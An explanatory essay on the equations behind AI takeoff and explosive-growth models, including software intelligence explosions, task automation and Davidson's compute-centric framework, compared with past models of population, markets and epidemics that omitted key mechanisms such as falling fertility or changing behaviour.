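# What quantitative models of AI takeoff and explosive growth may leave out

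## How a few equations produce an AI takeoff

Quantitative models of AI takeoff use a few equations to describe what happens to technology and the economy once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. "Takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human work to doing nearly all of it and beyond. Most of the models borrow from growth economics, the study of why output rises over decades. Many of them produce explosive growth, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising. An economy that expands by 2%, then 3%, then 5% is growing explosively, while one that expands by 2% every year is growing only exponentially.

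The idea of an AI takeoff predates these models. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to outdo any person at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explosion need not follow. If the difficulty of finding good ideas rises fast enough, each better machine may take longer to arrive than the one before.

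Much of the dispute between modellers and their critics is about what the equations leave out, such as tasks that machines cannot do, scarce computing hardware, slow adoption by firms, weak demand and government action. These objections are easier to assess alongside the core equations, which fit on a few lines.

### Research by people

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe ordinary technological progress (the sign ^ marks an exponent):

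dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. At λ = 0.5, doubling them raises it only about 1.4 times, because researchers repeat each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. At β = 0, a constant team improves technology by a constant percentage each year. The higher β is, the faster each advance uses up the easy discoveries.

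Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ L^λ A^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers, technology keeps improving, but its growth rate falls as A rises because the exponent on A is negative. Holding the growth rate steady requires a growing research workforce, and the rate then settles at λ/β times the workforce's growth rate. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of this literature, cites an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that λ/β is about one third. At that value, technology grows by 1% a year if the research workforce grows by 3% a year.

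Economists call such models semi-endogenous. Ideas come from research within the model, but the long-run rate of economic growth depends on population growth, which is set outside it. As long as people do the research and their numbers grow modestly, economic growth does not become explosive.

### Research by AI

Now suppose that AI systems can do everything a human researcher does. The size of the research workforce then depends on chips and software, no longer on births and training. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the step as

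L = C × A

where C is the compute (computing hardware and its running time) that developers devote to AI research workers, and A now stands for the efficiency of the AI software. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI workers. Putting this L into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and the growth rate becomes δ C^λ A^(λ−β). Everything now turns on the sign of λ − β. Each time A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ and the harder ideas divide it by 2^β. If λ exceeds β, the growth rate rises with every doubling, even though nobody adds a chip or hires anyone. If β exceeds λ, it falls with every doubling.

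Modellers usually state the condition as r = λ/β > 1 and call r the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. (The two definitions agree when effort grows at a steady rate. Ord's paper instead uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, whose threshold is also 1.) Those r doublings of efficiency supply r doublings of effort for the next round, so when r is above 1, each round produces more doublings than the last. The result is a software intelligence explosion, meaning self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software alone, with hardware and human staff held fixed.

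If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.2. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the first ten take about seven and a half years. The doubling times form a shrinking series, 1 + 0.93 + 0.87 and so on, which adds up to about 15, so A doubles infinitely many times and becomes infinite after about 15 years. If λ is 0.4 instead, with the same β, then r = 0.8. Each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, and the first ten take about fourteen years. A still rises without limit, but its growth rate falls towards zero and it never becomes infinite in finite time.

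Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, did the same calculation with numbers meant for the present AI industry. They set the gap between λ and β at 0.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, and after about 17 months progress is more than ten times faster than at the start. The number of doublings reaches infinity after about 19 months. With a gap of 0.1 and the same first doubling, that would take more than five years, so the predicted date depends heavily on the estimate of r.

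A singularity is a point in time at which a model's equation gives an infinite value. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the value to actually become infinite. An animal population can grow exponentially for a while and then level off because of overcrowding, and a curve that heads for infinity may likewise fit AI progress for a while and then stop fitting. Chan and colleagues add that r must eventually drop below 1 because progress will meet computational and physical limits, though nobody knows how far off those limits are. An r above 1 therefore implies a period of acceleration of unknown length, during which AI could improve a great deal.

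In this simple model, r determines whether growth explodes, but AI progress can still become very fast for a while when r is below 1. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers once expert-level AI exists at about today's running costs. They calculate this by dividing the amount of text OpenAI's hardware can generate in a day by the amount a model generates when doing a researcher's day of work. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. If the workforce grew a thousandfold, with λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, progress would immediately become about sixteen times faster, then lose about 7% of its pace with each doubling of efficiency (A). It would take about forty doublings for progress to slow to its original pace.

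The derivation handles the number of AI workers better than their quality. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" because A measures how many workers the chips can run, not how clever each one is. Ord treats it as something of a lower bound, since developers could also put research effort into making systems cleverer. Chan and colleagues cover that case by using A for the efficiency of training, so that a fixed stock of chips yields a more capable system. They then assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, which they call potentially questionable. Even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius, in which case gains in capability would matter more than the equation allows.

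### When machines do only some of the tasks

The step L = C × A assumes that AI does all of the research. For the years before that point, modellers split work into tasks. Trammell and Korinek set out the basic version, whose long-run consequences the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out. Output Y needs many different tasks. Machines can do a share b of them and only people can do the rest. Once machines are plentiful, it pays to give them every task they can do and to move people to the others. K machines then spread over the share b, and L workers crowd into the share 1−b:

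Y = [ b (K/b)^ρ + (1−b) (L/(1−b))^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

The exponent ρ expresses how easily one task can replace another. Economists more often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and more of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another. For example, a hospital with twice the scanners but the same number of nurses does not treat twice as many patients. The formula also applies to research if Y represents research effort and replaces L in Jones's equation.

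In a 2023 report for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson worked through an example in which AI takes over half of all tasks. The people who did those tasks move to the other half, which then has twice as many workers. If the machines produce as much per task as the people do, total output doubles. If the number of machines then grows without limit, output rises further but approaches a ceiling set by the human tasks. At Davidson's best guess of ρ = −0.5, which makes σ two thirds, the ceiling is eight times the original output.

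At that value of σ, the ceiling is 1/(1−b)^3. It is about 2 when machines do 20% of tasks, 64 at 75% and 1,000 at 90%. At 100%, there is no ceiling because no human tasks remain, and output grows in proportion to the number of machines. A model of this kind therefore produces mild effects for a long time and enormous ones near the end, so the last tasks to resist automation are a natural focus for critics.

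### Davidson's compute-centric framework

Davidson's report combined the research equation and the task equation in a simulation that projected dates. Davidson asked how many years would pass between the point when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and the point when it could readily take over all of them. "Readily" meant that organisations would profit from the switch and could complete it within a year if they prioritised it. Davidson conceded that 20% was fairly arbitrary, but 5% might reflect a single success such as driving, and by 50% the world might already look transformed. At 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to a world output of about $100 trillion if firms used it wherever it was profitable.

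Davidson measured the gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, each operation counts as ten of the old ones. Davidson guessed that, with 2020 algorithms, training AI would take 10^32 operations for 20% of tasks and 10^36 for all of them. Effective compute therefore had to grow 10,000-fold during takeoff.

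Davidson acknowledged that the evidence for that gap was weak. Correlations between brain size and IQ in people suggested a gap of about two orders of magnitude. A comparison of OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose training runs differed about 300-fold, suggested about five. That estimate relied on a guess that two more improvements the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would cross the gap. Davidson thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible.

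The effective compute of the largest training run is the product of three quantities, each with a feedback loop: software efficiency, the number of operations a dollar buys, and the dollars developers spend.

- **Investment.** Once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, investors in the model "wake up". The share of the world's AI chips in the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap, while total spending on chips doubles about every three years. AI also raises world output, which leaves more money to spend.
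- **Hardware.** Human researchers and AI workers together feed a Jones-type equation for chips, so a dollar buys more operations.
- **Software.** A similar equation turns research effort into better algorithms.

At each time step, the simulation calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and finds the share of tasks that AI can do with it. It assigns those tasks to AI in the production of goods and services, in hardware research and in software research, which *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* treats as three separate production functions. It then calculates how much software, hardware and spending change before the next step. More effective compute leads to more automation, which makes effective compute grow faster.

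Davidson built some limits into the model. Physical capital was a separate input that neither people nor AI could replace, and compute for experiments had the same role in software research. Davidson guessed that with unlimited AI workers but no extra capital, world output would rise about sixfold and then stop growing.

The estimate of takeoff length changed as Davidson added pieces:

| Version of the calculation | Length of takeoff |
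|---|---|
| Human investment only, simple sum | about 8 years |
| Human investment only, full simulation with more bottlenecks | about 12 years |
| Full simulation with AI doing part of the work | about 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 runs with randomly drawn inputs | 2.9 years |

The last row shows the headline result, a median of about three years. Automation shortens the time from twelve years to five. The random draws shorten it further because they favour a smaller gap (a median of 3.3 orders of magnitude) and allow for AI research being easier to automate than the rest of the economy. A tenth of the runs took less than 0.8 years and another tenth took more than 12.5. The project's website gives a median of 3.6 years instead.

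These numbers date from 2023. The median year for full cognitive automation was 2043. Davidson made the deliberately cautious assumption that software efficiency doubled every two and a half years before investment picked up. In Chan and colleagues' calculation three years later, the doubling time is four and a half months. Critics have questioned other inputs too, but later models have kept much of the structure.

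### Research, capability and the economy

A three-year takeoff in Davidson's sense describes what AI could do. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expected actual use to grow much more slowly, taking perhaps ten years to go from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, provided developers keep AI aligned with human aims. Much confusion in this field comes from treating AI research progress, AI capability and economic output as one thing.

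Cunningham and colleagues give each its own equation. Human labour and AI capability produce better algorithms; better algorithms and training compute produce capability; capability raises economic output. To every link they attach an elasticity, the percentage change in the result when the input rises by 1%. Algorithmic progress accelerates by itself if

(effect of existing efficiency on new improvements) + (effect of capability on new improvements) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

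In Jones's notation, the first term is 1 − β. If AI does all the research and its labour rises one for one with A, the product after that term is λ, and the condition simplifies to λ > β. The longer form is useful because it shows where the loop can break. Better algorithms might stop making AI more capable, or more capable AI might stop helping with research.

That condition does not include economic output. AI could become extremely good at optimising its own algorithms, where a quick test shows whether a change worked, without becoming much better at most paid work. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration.

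The economy can also take off without a research loop. Trammell and Korinek consider machines that can replace workers throughout production, including in making more machines. Output then grows exponentially even if technology stands still, and the growth rate rises if technology improves. In their account, automating research alone has a much smaller effect. If production still needs people and λ/β is one third, the long-run growth rate of technology rises from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If both production and research are automated, their semi-endogenous model gives a singularity for any positive β, as long as natural resources do not become a hard limit.

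AI can produce explosive growth in these models because it makes labour something a society can accumulate. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) that semi-endogenous models generally give explosive growth once people can reinvest output to get more labour, as they already do to get more machines. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer used a similar model, in which population grew along with output, to explain why growth had sped up over the past million years.

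*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback loops between research sectors with feedback from output to research budgets. In its simple simulation, full automation of software research plus 5% automation elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. The research organisation Forethought roughly estimates the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgements, and the two loops with better odds depend on factories, so each cycle takes longer.

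Inconsistent vocabulary adds to the confusion. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself with no human help. The Cunningham paper, which two METR researchers helped write, uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" instead.

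The modellers are a small and overlapping group. Growth economists such as Jones, Aghion, Korinek, Trammell and Halperin supplied most of the equations, although Ord notes that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec wrote equations decades ago in which AI labour speeds up hardware progress. Davidson now works at Forethought. Chan's co-authors include Davidson and Korinek, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The research organisation Epoch AI programmed Davidson's simulation, as it describes in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, and later built its own larger economic model, GATE. In GATE's documentation, Epoch AI recommends the model for general patterns and warns that its numerical predictions are much less reliable.

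## What outsiders' models of populations, markets and epidemics left out

Specialists in several fields have complained that an outsider's equations were mathematically correct but had a missing mechanism, meaning a process that affects the real outcome but that the model omits or treats as constant. Well-documented examples come from physicists, engineers and economists who moved into demography, finance and epidemiology. The oldest of these models uses almost the same equation as models of a software intelligence explosion, and the date on which it predicted an infinite value passed in November 2026.

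### A population curve that reached infinity in 2026

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a short paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Von Foerster was a physicist, and all three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it becomes crowded, because its members compete for food. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that the reverse could hold for humans. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming natural hazards and raising living standards. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the size of the population, N:

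dN/dt = a N^(1+1/k)

Here a and k are constants that the modeller estimates from data. The growth rate is a N^(1/k), so 1/k plays the same role as λ − β in the software equation. Any positive value of 1/k produces a singularity.

The group found 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the solution of the equation to them. With t as the year, the result was

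N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The curve typically missed the data by about 7%. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population roughly doubles each time the number of years left until 2026.87 halves. Charlemagne, using the same method on the data of his own day, would have estimated the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30, according to the paper.

The paper gave an error band of plus or minus five and a half years, so it did not support predicting an exact day. In Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the exact day was a joke. The error band was also narrower than the real uncertainty, because it measured how well the data fixed the curve, assuming that the population would keep following it. The paper's subtitle did state that condition: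 the population would approach infinity if it grew as it had in the previous two millennia.

Ansley Coale, a Princeton demographer, objected to the 1960 equation in *Science* in 1961, and von Foerster's group replied in the same issue. Demographers explain population growth through fertility and mortality, which they usually study separately by age and region. The equation merges births and deaths into a single rate, which hides a limit. As Hart notes in *News just in* (2026), the world had about 32 births a year for every 1,000 people in 1960. At that birth rate, the population would have grown by only 3.2% a year even if nobody had died. The equation's growth rate passes 3.2% in 1996 and reaches almost 10% at the end of 2016. Falling death rates could have kept the population on the curve for a few decades, but after that birth rates would have had to climb steeply.

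The equation nevertheless did well for about thirty years. The table compares its predictions with the years when world population reached 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 billion.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Equation's yearly growth since previous row | Actual yearly growth since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 | – | – |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 | 2.2% | 1.7% |
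| 1999 | 6.6 | 6 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2022 | 37 | 8 | 7.8% | 1.3% |

Supporters noticed the good fit. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1975 article in *Science* on whether doomsday was on target, and a 1987 one reporting that the population was still ahead of schedule. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* finds it ahead even in 1994.

Sources disagree about when the equation failed. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy faltered around 1993, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the divergence from the late 1970s. The last two columns of the table suggest why both dates are defensible. Actual growth fell below the equation's growth during the 1970s, but the population was already above the curve and stayed above it for more than a decade longer. During that time, anyone who checked only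 the total would have thought the forecast was still succeeding.

The forecast failed because fertility fell. By Hart's figures, women had five children on average in 1960 and now have 2.2, and births per 1,000 people have halved. Many people in 1960 expected something else, above all famine, to stop the growth. *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth* finds that war, poverty, hunger and infectious disease seem not to have checked global growth, and that only the decline in fertility has begun to slow it. Von Foerster's group correctly expected technology to keep people fed, but wrote that our descendants would be "squeezed to death" instead of starving. The world now has about 8.3 billion people, as DeGeurin reports in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), and people in dozens of countries worry about too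 few births.

The anniversary revived an argument about whether von Foerster had overlooked fertility. Cohen thinks von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Javier Birchenall's retrospective for *Science* described the paper's early successes and eventual failure. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) replies that Birchenall took a joke seriously. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, reads it as a deliberately absurd extrapolation, meant to show that past data cannot predict a society able to regulate itself.

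The 1960 paper gives each side some support. It proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate by about half and bring the average family to just over two children, and it mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one way to do this. Birth rates then fell by almost exactly that much, though in most countries without any such tax. The paper had therefore identified the mechanism and even estimated its size, but it discussed the mechanism only in words. Its equation has no variable through which a change in family size could act, and the equation was what people remembered and refitted.

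### From population to economic growth

The population curve reached the AI debate through economics, where Kremer's 1993 model gave it an explanation. In the model, each person has some chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology improves faster when there are more people. Better technology produces more food, and the population grows until income per person is back at subsistence level. Population size thus tracks technology, while the growth rate of technology is proportional to population size. The population's growth rate is therefore proportional to its size, which is von Foerster's equation with k = 1.

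Kremer also tested whether more people produce more ideas by comparing regions that had been cut off from one another. Rising seas separated these populations when the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago. If more people do produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest by the time European ships reconnected them around 1500. Europe, Asia and Africa together were ahead of the Americas, which were ahead of Australia, with Tasmania last. These are only a handful of cases, but they support the mechanism in a way that another good fit to world population would not. In the fuller version of Kremer's model, people also have fewer children once they become rich enough, and population growth slows, which von Foerster's equation did not include.

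David Roodman extended the approach to total output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy. The paper fitted a similar equation to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE and added random shocks, so the model gave a range of futures instead of a single curve. Its middle estimate for when output becomes infinite was 2047. Roodman did not expect infinite output and took the result as a sign that the system is unstable. In a version where production uses up natural resources, the economy could also collapse. Output in recent decades had grown more slowly than the fitted equation implied.

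Falling fertility can explain that slowdown too. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Once richer families began having fewer children, extra output no longer produced extra inventors. It went into machines such as tractors, which replaced farm labor but didn't come up with new ideas. In the takeoff models, extra output can buy AI systems that do research, so the old acceleration could resume. The failure of the 1960 forecast therefore counts against extrapolating the curve, but it does not settle whether AI could make extra output lead to more ideas again.

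The physicists Johansen and Sornette also refitted the curve in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), using data up to the end of the 1990s for population, world output and stock market indices. They put the singularity at 2052, plus or minus ten years, for both population and the economy. A simpler version of their formula gave 2078 for population, and they warned that many different curves fitted the data almost equally well. They interpreted the date as a sign of an abrupt change of regime. Population growth had already peaked at 2.1% a year in 1970, which suggested to them that the change had begun.

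Demographers divide a population by age, region and stage of development. Johansen and Sornette defended their method by arguing that such detail can hide the overall pattern, and compared the problem to predicting when a material under stress will break. Materials scientists often study the sound of individual tiny cracks, but the combined sound of all the cracks gives a better forecast because failure comes from the cracks acting together. The argument is reasonable for a material whose cracks keep interacting in the same way until it breaks, but people changed how many children they had.

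Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found that the hyperbola fits only the years from 1700 to 2000. Growth was slower before then and sped up roughly fourfold around 1700, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If this fit is right, the single law that von Foerster's group saw across two thousand years was partly a product of sparse early data. The new hyperbola has its singularity in 2030. Because the data after 2000 depart from that curve, Yakovenko added a term that keeps the population finite and replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion in the same year.

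This repair matches the recent data without explaining them. The added term sets how sharply the curve bends, and Yakovenko chose its value to fit the slowdown. It does not represent births, deaths or anything that might influence them. It also makes the curve symmetrical around the peak, so the population would fall to about 5.8 billion by 2062. Demographers, who work from fertility and mortality, expect it to keep growing to about 10.3 billion towards the end of this century. The two forecasts are based on much the same history but differ by billions of people within forty years.

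*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) raises two further problems. First, statistical error makes it almost impossible to estimate the date of a singularity reliably. The fits from 1960 to 2025 illustrate this, with dates ranging from 2026 to 2078. Second, the singularity disappears when the model moves in steps instead of continuously. Real populations grow by generations. If each generation is larger than the last by some finite factor, growth can accelerate, but the population cannot become infinite after a finite number of generations.

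### Models of wealth without production

In the 1990s, many physicists began studying markets and called the new field econophysics. Four economists, Mauro Gallegati, Steve Keen, Thomas Lux and Paul Ormerod, criticised it in a 2006 paper, "Worrying Trends in Econophysics". They were unusually friendly critics who had little sympathy for orthodox economics and published in physics journals.

The economists had four complaints about econophysicists. They said econophysicists did not know what economists had already done, resisted rigorous statistics, and expected to find universal laws in many areas of economic life, as physicists do in nature. The fourth complaint, which worried the economists most, was that the theoretical models came from physics and did not suit an economy.

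Their main example was a family of models that treat money like energy in a gas. When two gas molecules collide, one gains the energy that the other loses. In the economic version, two people meet at random and some money passes from one to the other, so the total never changes. Adrian Drăgulescu and Yakovenko, who later refitted the population curve, had shown in 2000 that such trading leads to a stable, unequal distribution, whatever the starting one. The number of people with a given amount of money falls exponentially as the amount rises. About 63% of people end up with less than the average, and the richest tenth hold about a third of the money.

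The result is striking for such a simple model, since nobody in it starts out cleverer or luckier than anyone else. But its people only trade and never make anything, so average income cannot rise. The four economists accepted that a fixed total might be roughly right for a hunter-gatherer society. They argued that income in an industrial economy comes from production, so a model without production cannot describe how people earn it. Better parameter estimates would not help, because the model has no parameter for production.

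The critics still credited physicists with establishing that very large price changes are much more common than a bell curve implies. They also praised the finding that measured correlations between asset prices are mostly unreliable, which undermines standard advice on how to spread investments. *Why Oh Why Can't We Have Better Econophysics?* (2007), an essay by a statistician who had trained as a physicist, points out that both successes come from finance, where physicists had huge amounts of good data and were only trying to describe patterns. With that much data, even crude methods can give the right answer. Problems arose when physicists tried to explain causes, often with much less data.

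The essay also suggests a reason why physicists were comfortable leaving things out. Many econophysicists came from the study of phase transitions, such as the change from liquid to gas. Close to a transition, very different materials behave alike, so a crude model can give exact answers as long as it has a few features right. Physicists trained on such problems learn that details rarely matter, but nobody has shown that this is true of economies. Physicists wrote a great many papers on the "minority game", in which each player picks one of two options and those who chose the less popular one win, and they applied the results to financial markets. The players in these models chose by looking up recent results in a fixed table, although psychologists and economists had already studied how people choose in such situations and found that they don't choose this way.

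The physicist Joseph McCauley replied to the four economists and accepted much of their case, saying he had long made similar criticisms himself. He disagreed with some of their complaints and with part of their proposed remedy. Ormerod (2016), in *Ten years after "Worrying trends in econophysics"*, found that two of the original complaints still stood. Econophysicists still knew too little of the economics literature and were too weak in statistics for most economists to take notice. Ormerod still thought physicists could improve economics, for instance by showing how networks of firms and people contribute to booms and recessions.

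Economists also left important mechanisms out of their models, despite knowing their field well. Bouchaud, a physicist who works at an investment firm, agrees in *Econophysics* (2019) that econophysics has produced too many bad papers and has had very little influence on mainstream economics. But he observes that the standard economic model at the time of the 2008 financial crisis described mild fluctuations around a stable state, and was therefore of little use in the crisis. The model lacked a mechanism that had interested physicists, in which people's reactions to one another can turn a small disturbance into a crash.

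Bouchaud also separates models by purpose, which helps in deciding how much an omission matters. Some summarise a pattern in the data without explaining it, as von Foerster's curve does. Some are metaphors that use unrealistic assumptions to show how a surprising result could come about. Others try to reproduce the world from the bottom up. The money-exchange model works well as a metaphor because it shows that chance alone can produce a lot of inequality. Leaving out production doesn't undermine that result, but a model meant to explain where income comes from can't leave it out. Similarly, a takeoff model with one feedback loop can show that acceleration is possible, but a modeller who uses it to predict a date needs a good reason for each omission.

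### Epidemics and changing behaviour

In epidemics, people can change the course of events within weeks. The simplest standard model divides a population into people who can still catch a disease, people who have it, and people who have recovered and are immune. Its main parameter is the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune yet. Suppose it is 2.5, roughly the early estimate for COVID-19. Once 60% of people have had the disease, only 40% of a patient's contacts can still catch it. Each case then infects 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 other person, and the number of infected people stops rising. Those already infected go on passing the disease to others for a while, so the epidemic overshoots. The final share of people infected, z, solves

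1 − z = e^(−2.5z)

which gives z = 0.89, so about 89% of people catch the disease.

This calculation assumes that people keep up their usual contacts while almost everyone around them falls ill. If they cut their contacts by 40% throughout, the reproduction number drops to 1.5 and the final share infected to 58%. If they cut them by 60%, it drops to 1 and the epidemic never takes off. In practice people become more careful when deaths rise and relax when deaths fall. Infections can then level off or come in waves, whereas the simple model always gives a single peak.

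Fitting a curve to the data does not avoid the problem. In the spring of 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington, forecast American deaths from Covid-19 by fitting a bell-shaped curve to the daily counts, without modelling how infection spreads. Roman Marchant and colleagues checked the forecasts for each state in *Learning as we go* (2020). The first model's ranges should have contained the next day's deaths 95% of the time, but the true number fell outside them up to 70% of the time.

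Outsiders also helped to add the changes in behaviour that epidemic models had often left out. Some epidemiologists had modelled these changes before 2020, but that year many economists, who are used to asking how people respond to costs and risks, took up the problem. In *The Macroeconomics of Epidemics* (2020), Martin Eichenbaum, Sergio Rebelo and Mathias Trabandt let people in the standard epidemic model decide how much to shop and work, knowing that both could infect them. People in the model chose to shop and work less, which reduced deaths but deepened the recession.

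Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson then estimated how much of the change came from people's own choices. They used mobile phone records to compare customers in neighbouring areas with different rules. Visits to businesses fell by 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions accounted for only 7 of those points. A forecast that included every lockdown order but ignored voluntary caution would have missed most of the fall.

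### Three questions about an omission

These cases suggest three questions to ask when someone says that a model leaves something out.

A model can leave a mechanism out entirely or include it but hold it fixed. If the mechanism is held fixed, the equations already have a place for it, and anyone can rerun the model with another value or let the value change. The simple epidemic model includes a contact rate, so the economists only had to make it respond to risk. The money-exchange model has no production, so its users would have to build a different model to add it. The basic software loop has both kinds of omission. It holds compute fixed, and it leaves out generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one AI system to the successor it helped build.

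*Does it change whether growth explodes, when it does, or only the level reached?* In von Foerster's equation, the answer depends on which part the mechanism changes. Suppose that from 1958 on, some drag had halved the constant a. The population would have grown half as fast at every size, and the remaining 69 years would have become 138. The singularity would have moved from 2026 to about 2096, but not disappeared. It disappears only if something stops the growth rate from rising with the size of the population. Falling fertility did that, because fertility fell further as societies grew richer. Governments and the public might also react more strongly to fast AI progress as it continues. A drag of constant strength mostly delays an explosion, while one that strengthens as growth proceeds can prevent it. A ceiling on output, such as the one that human tasks impose in the task model, may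 allow rapid acceleration for a while and then end it, in which case the height of the ceiling matters most.

An omission can also make a model too cautious. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's hyperbola as an approximation to a fuller equation. The approximation holds only while the population is small, so it breaks down near the singularity. But the terms it drops are all positive, so the population grows even faster in the fuller equation.

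A mechanism is much more useful to a forecaster if its size can be measured from evidence other than the curve it is supposed to correct. Demographers can count births, and Goolsbee and Syverson could count visits to shops. Yakovenko's extra term cannot be measured independently, so the only way to test it is to wait and see whether the population peaks in 2030. A proposed mechanism that nobody can measure is still a reason to widen the range of possible outcomes, but it gives little guidance on how far to move the central forecast.

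## Essential tasks that resist automation

Many AI researchers expect AI to speed up economic growth sharply, while many economists expect a modest effect for decades. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of this disagreement to essential work that machines cannot yet do. The takeoff models already account for such work, and the task formula in Davidson's simulation includes human tasks. The dispute is about the value of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and above all about how fast the remaining human tasks will disappear.

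### Why unlimited software adds only about 2%

Suppose a firm needs 100 hours of work to complete a job, and 2 of those hours are spent on software. If software became instant and free, each job would still take 98 hours, so the firm could complete only about 2% more jobs. The task formula gives the same answer when σ is 0.5.

Economists use the term "weak link" for an essential task that limits total output. The idea owes much to Michael Kremer's 1993 paper on the "O-ring" theory of development. The O-rings were rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger. They caused it to explode in 1986 by leaking in cold weather, and perfecting every other part would not have prevented the explosion.

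The most detailed study of weak links and AI comes from two Stanford economists. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, consider a group of tasks that makes up a share s of GDP. If those tasks become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

This is finite whenever σ and s are both below 1. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited software raises output by about 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1% at σ = 0.3.

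The formula assumes that nobody changes jobs, which matters a great deal when machines take over most of the work. Suppose people do all tasks at first, each task costs the same, and machines then become infinitely productive at 90% of them. At σ = 0.5, a job that took 100 hours now takes 10, so output rises 10-fold. But nine tenths of the workers now have nothing to do. If they all move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets ten times as many workers and output rises another 10-fold, for a total of 100-fold. The formula's exponent is therefore 1/(1−σ) instead of σ/(1−σ) when workers are free to move.

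| σ | Unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Unlimited cognitive labour (a third of GDP) | Unlimited output on 90% of tasks, workers stay put | Unlimited output on 90% of tasks, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.5% | +11% | 1.8-fold | 18-fold |
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.67 | +4% | +125% | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3, while Davidson's best guess in 2023 was two thirds. That difference alone raises the gain from automating 90% of tasks from 27-fold to 1,000-fold.

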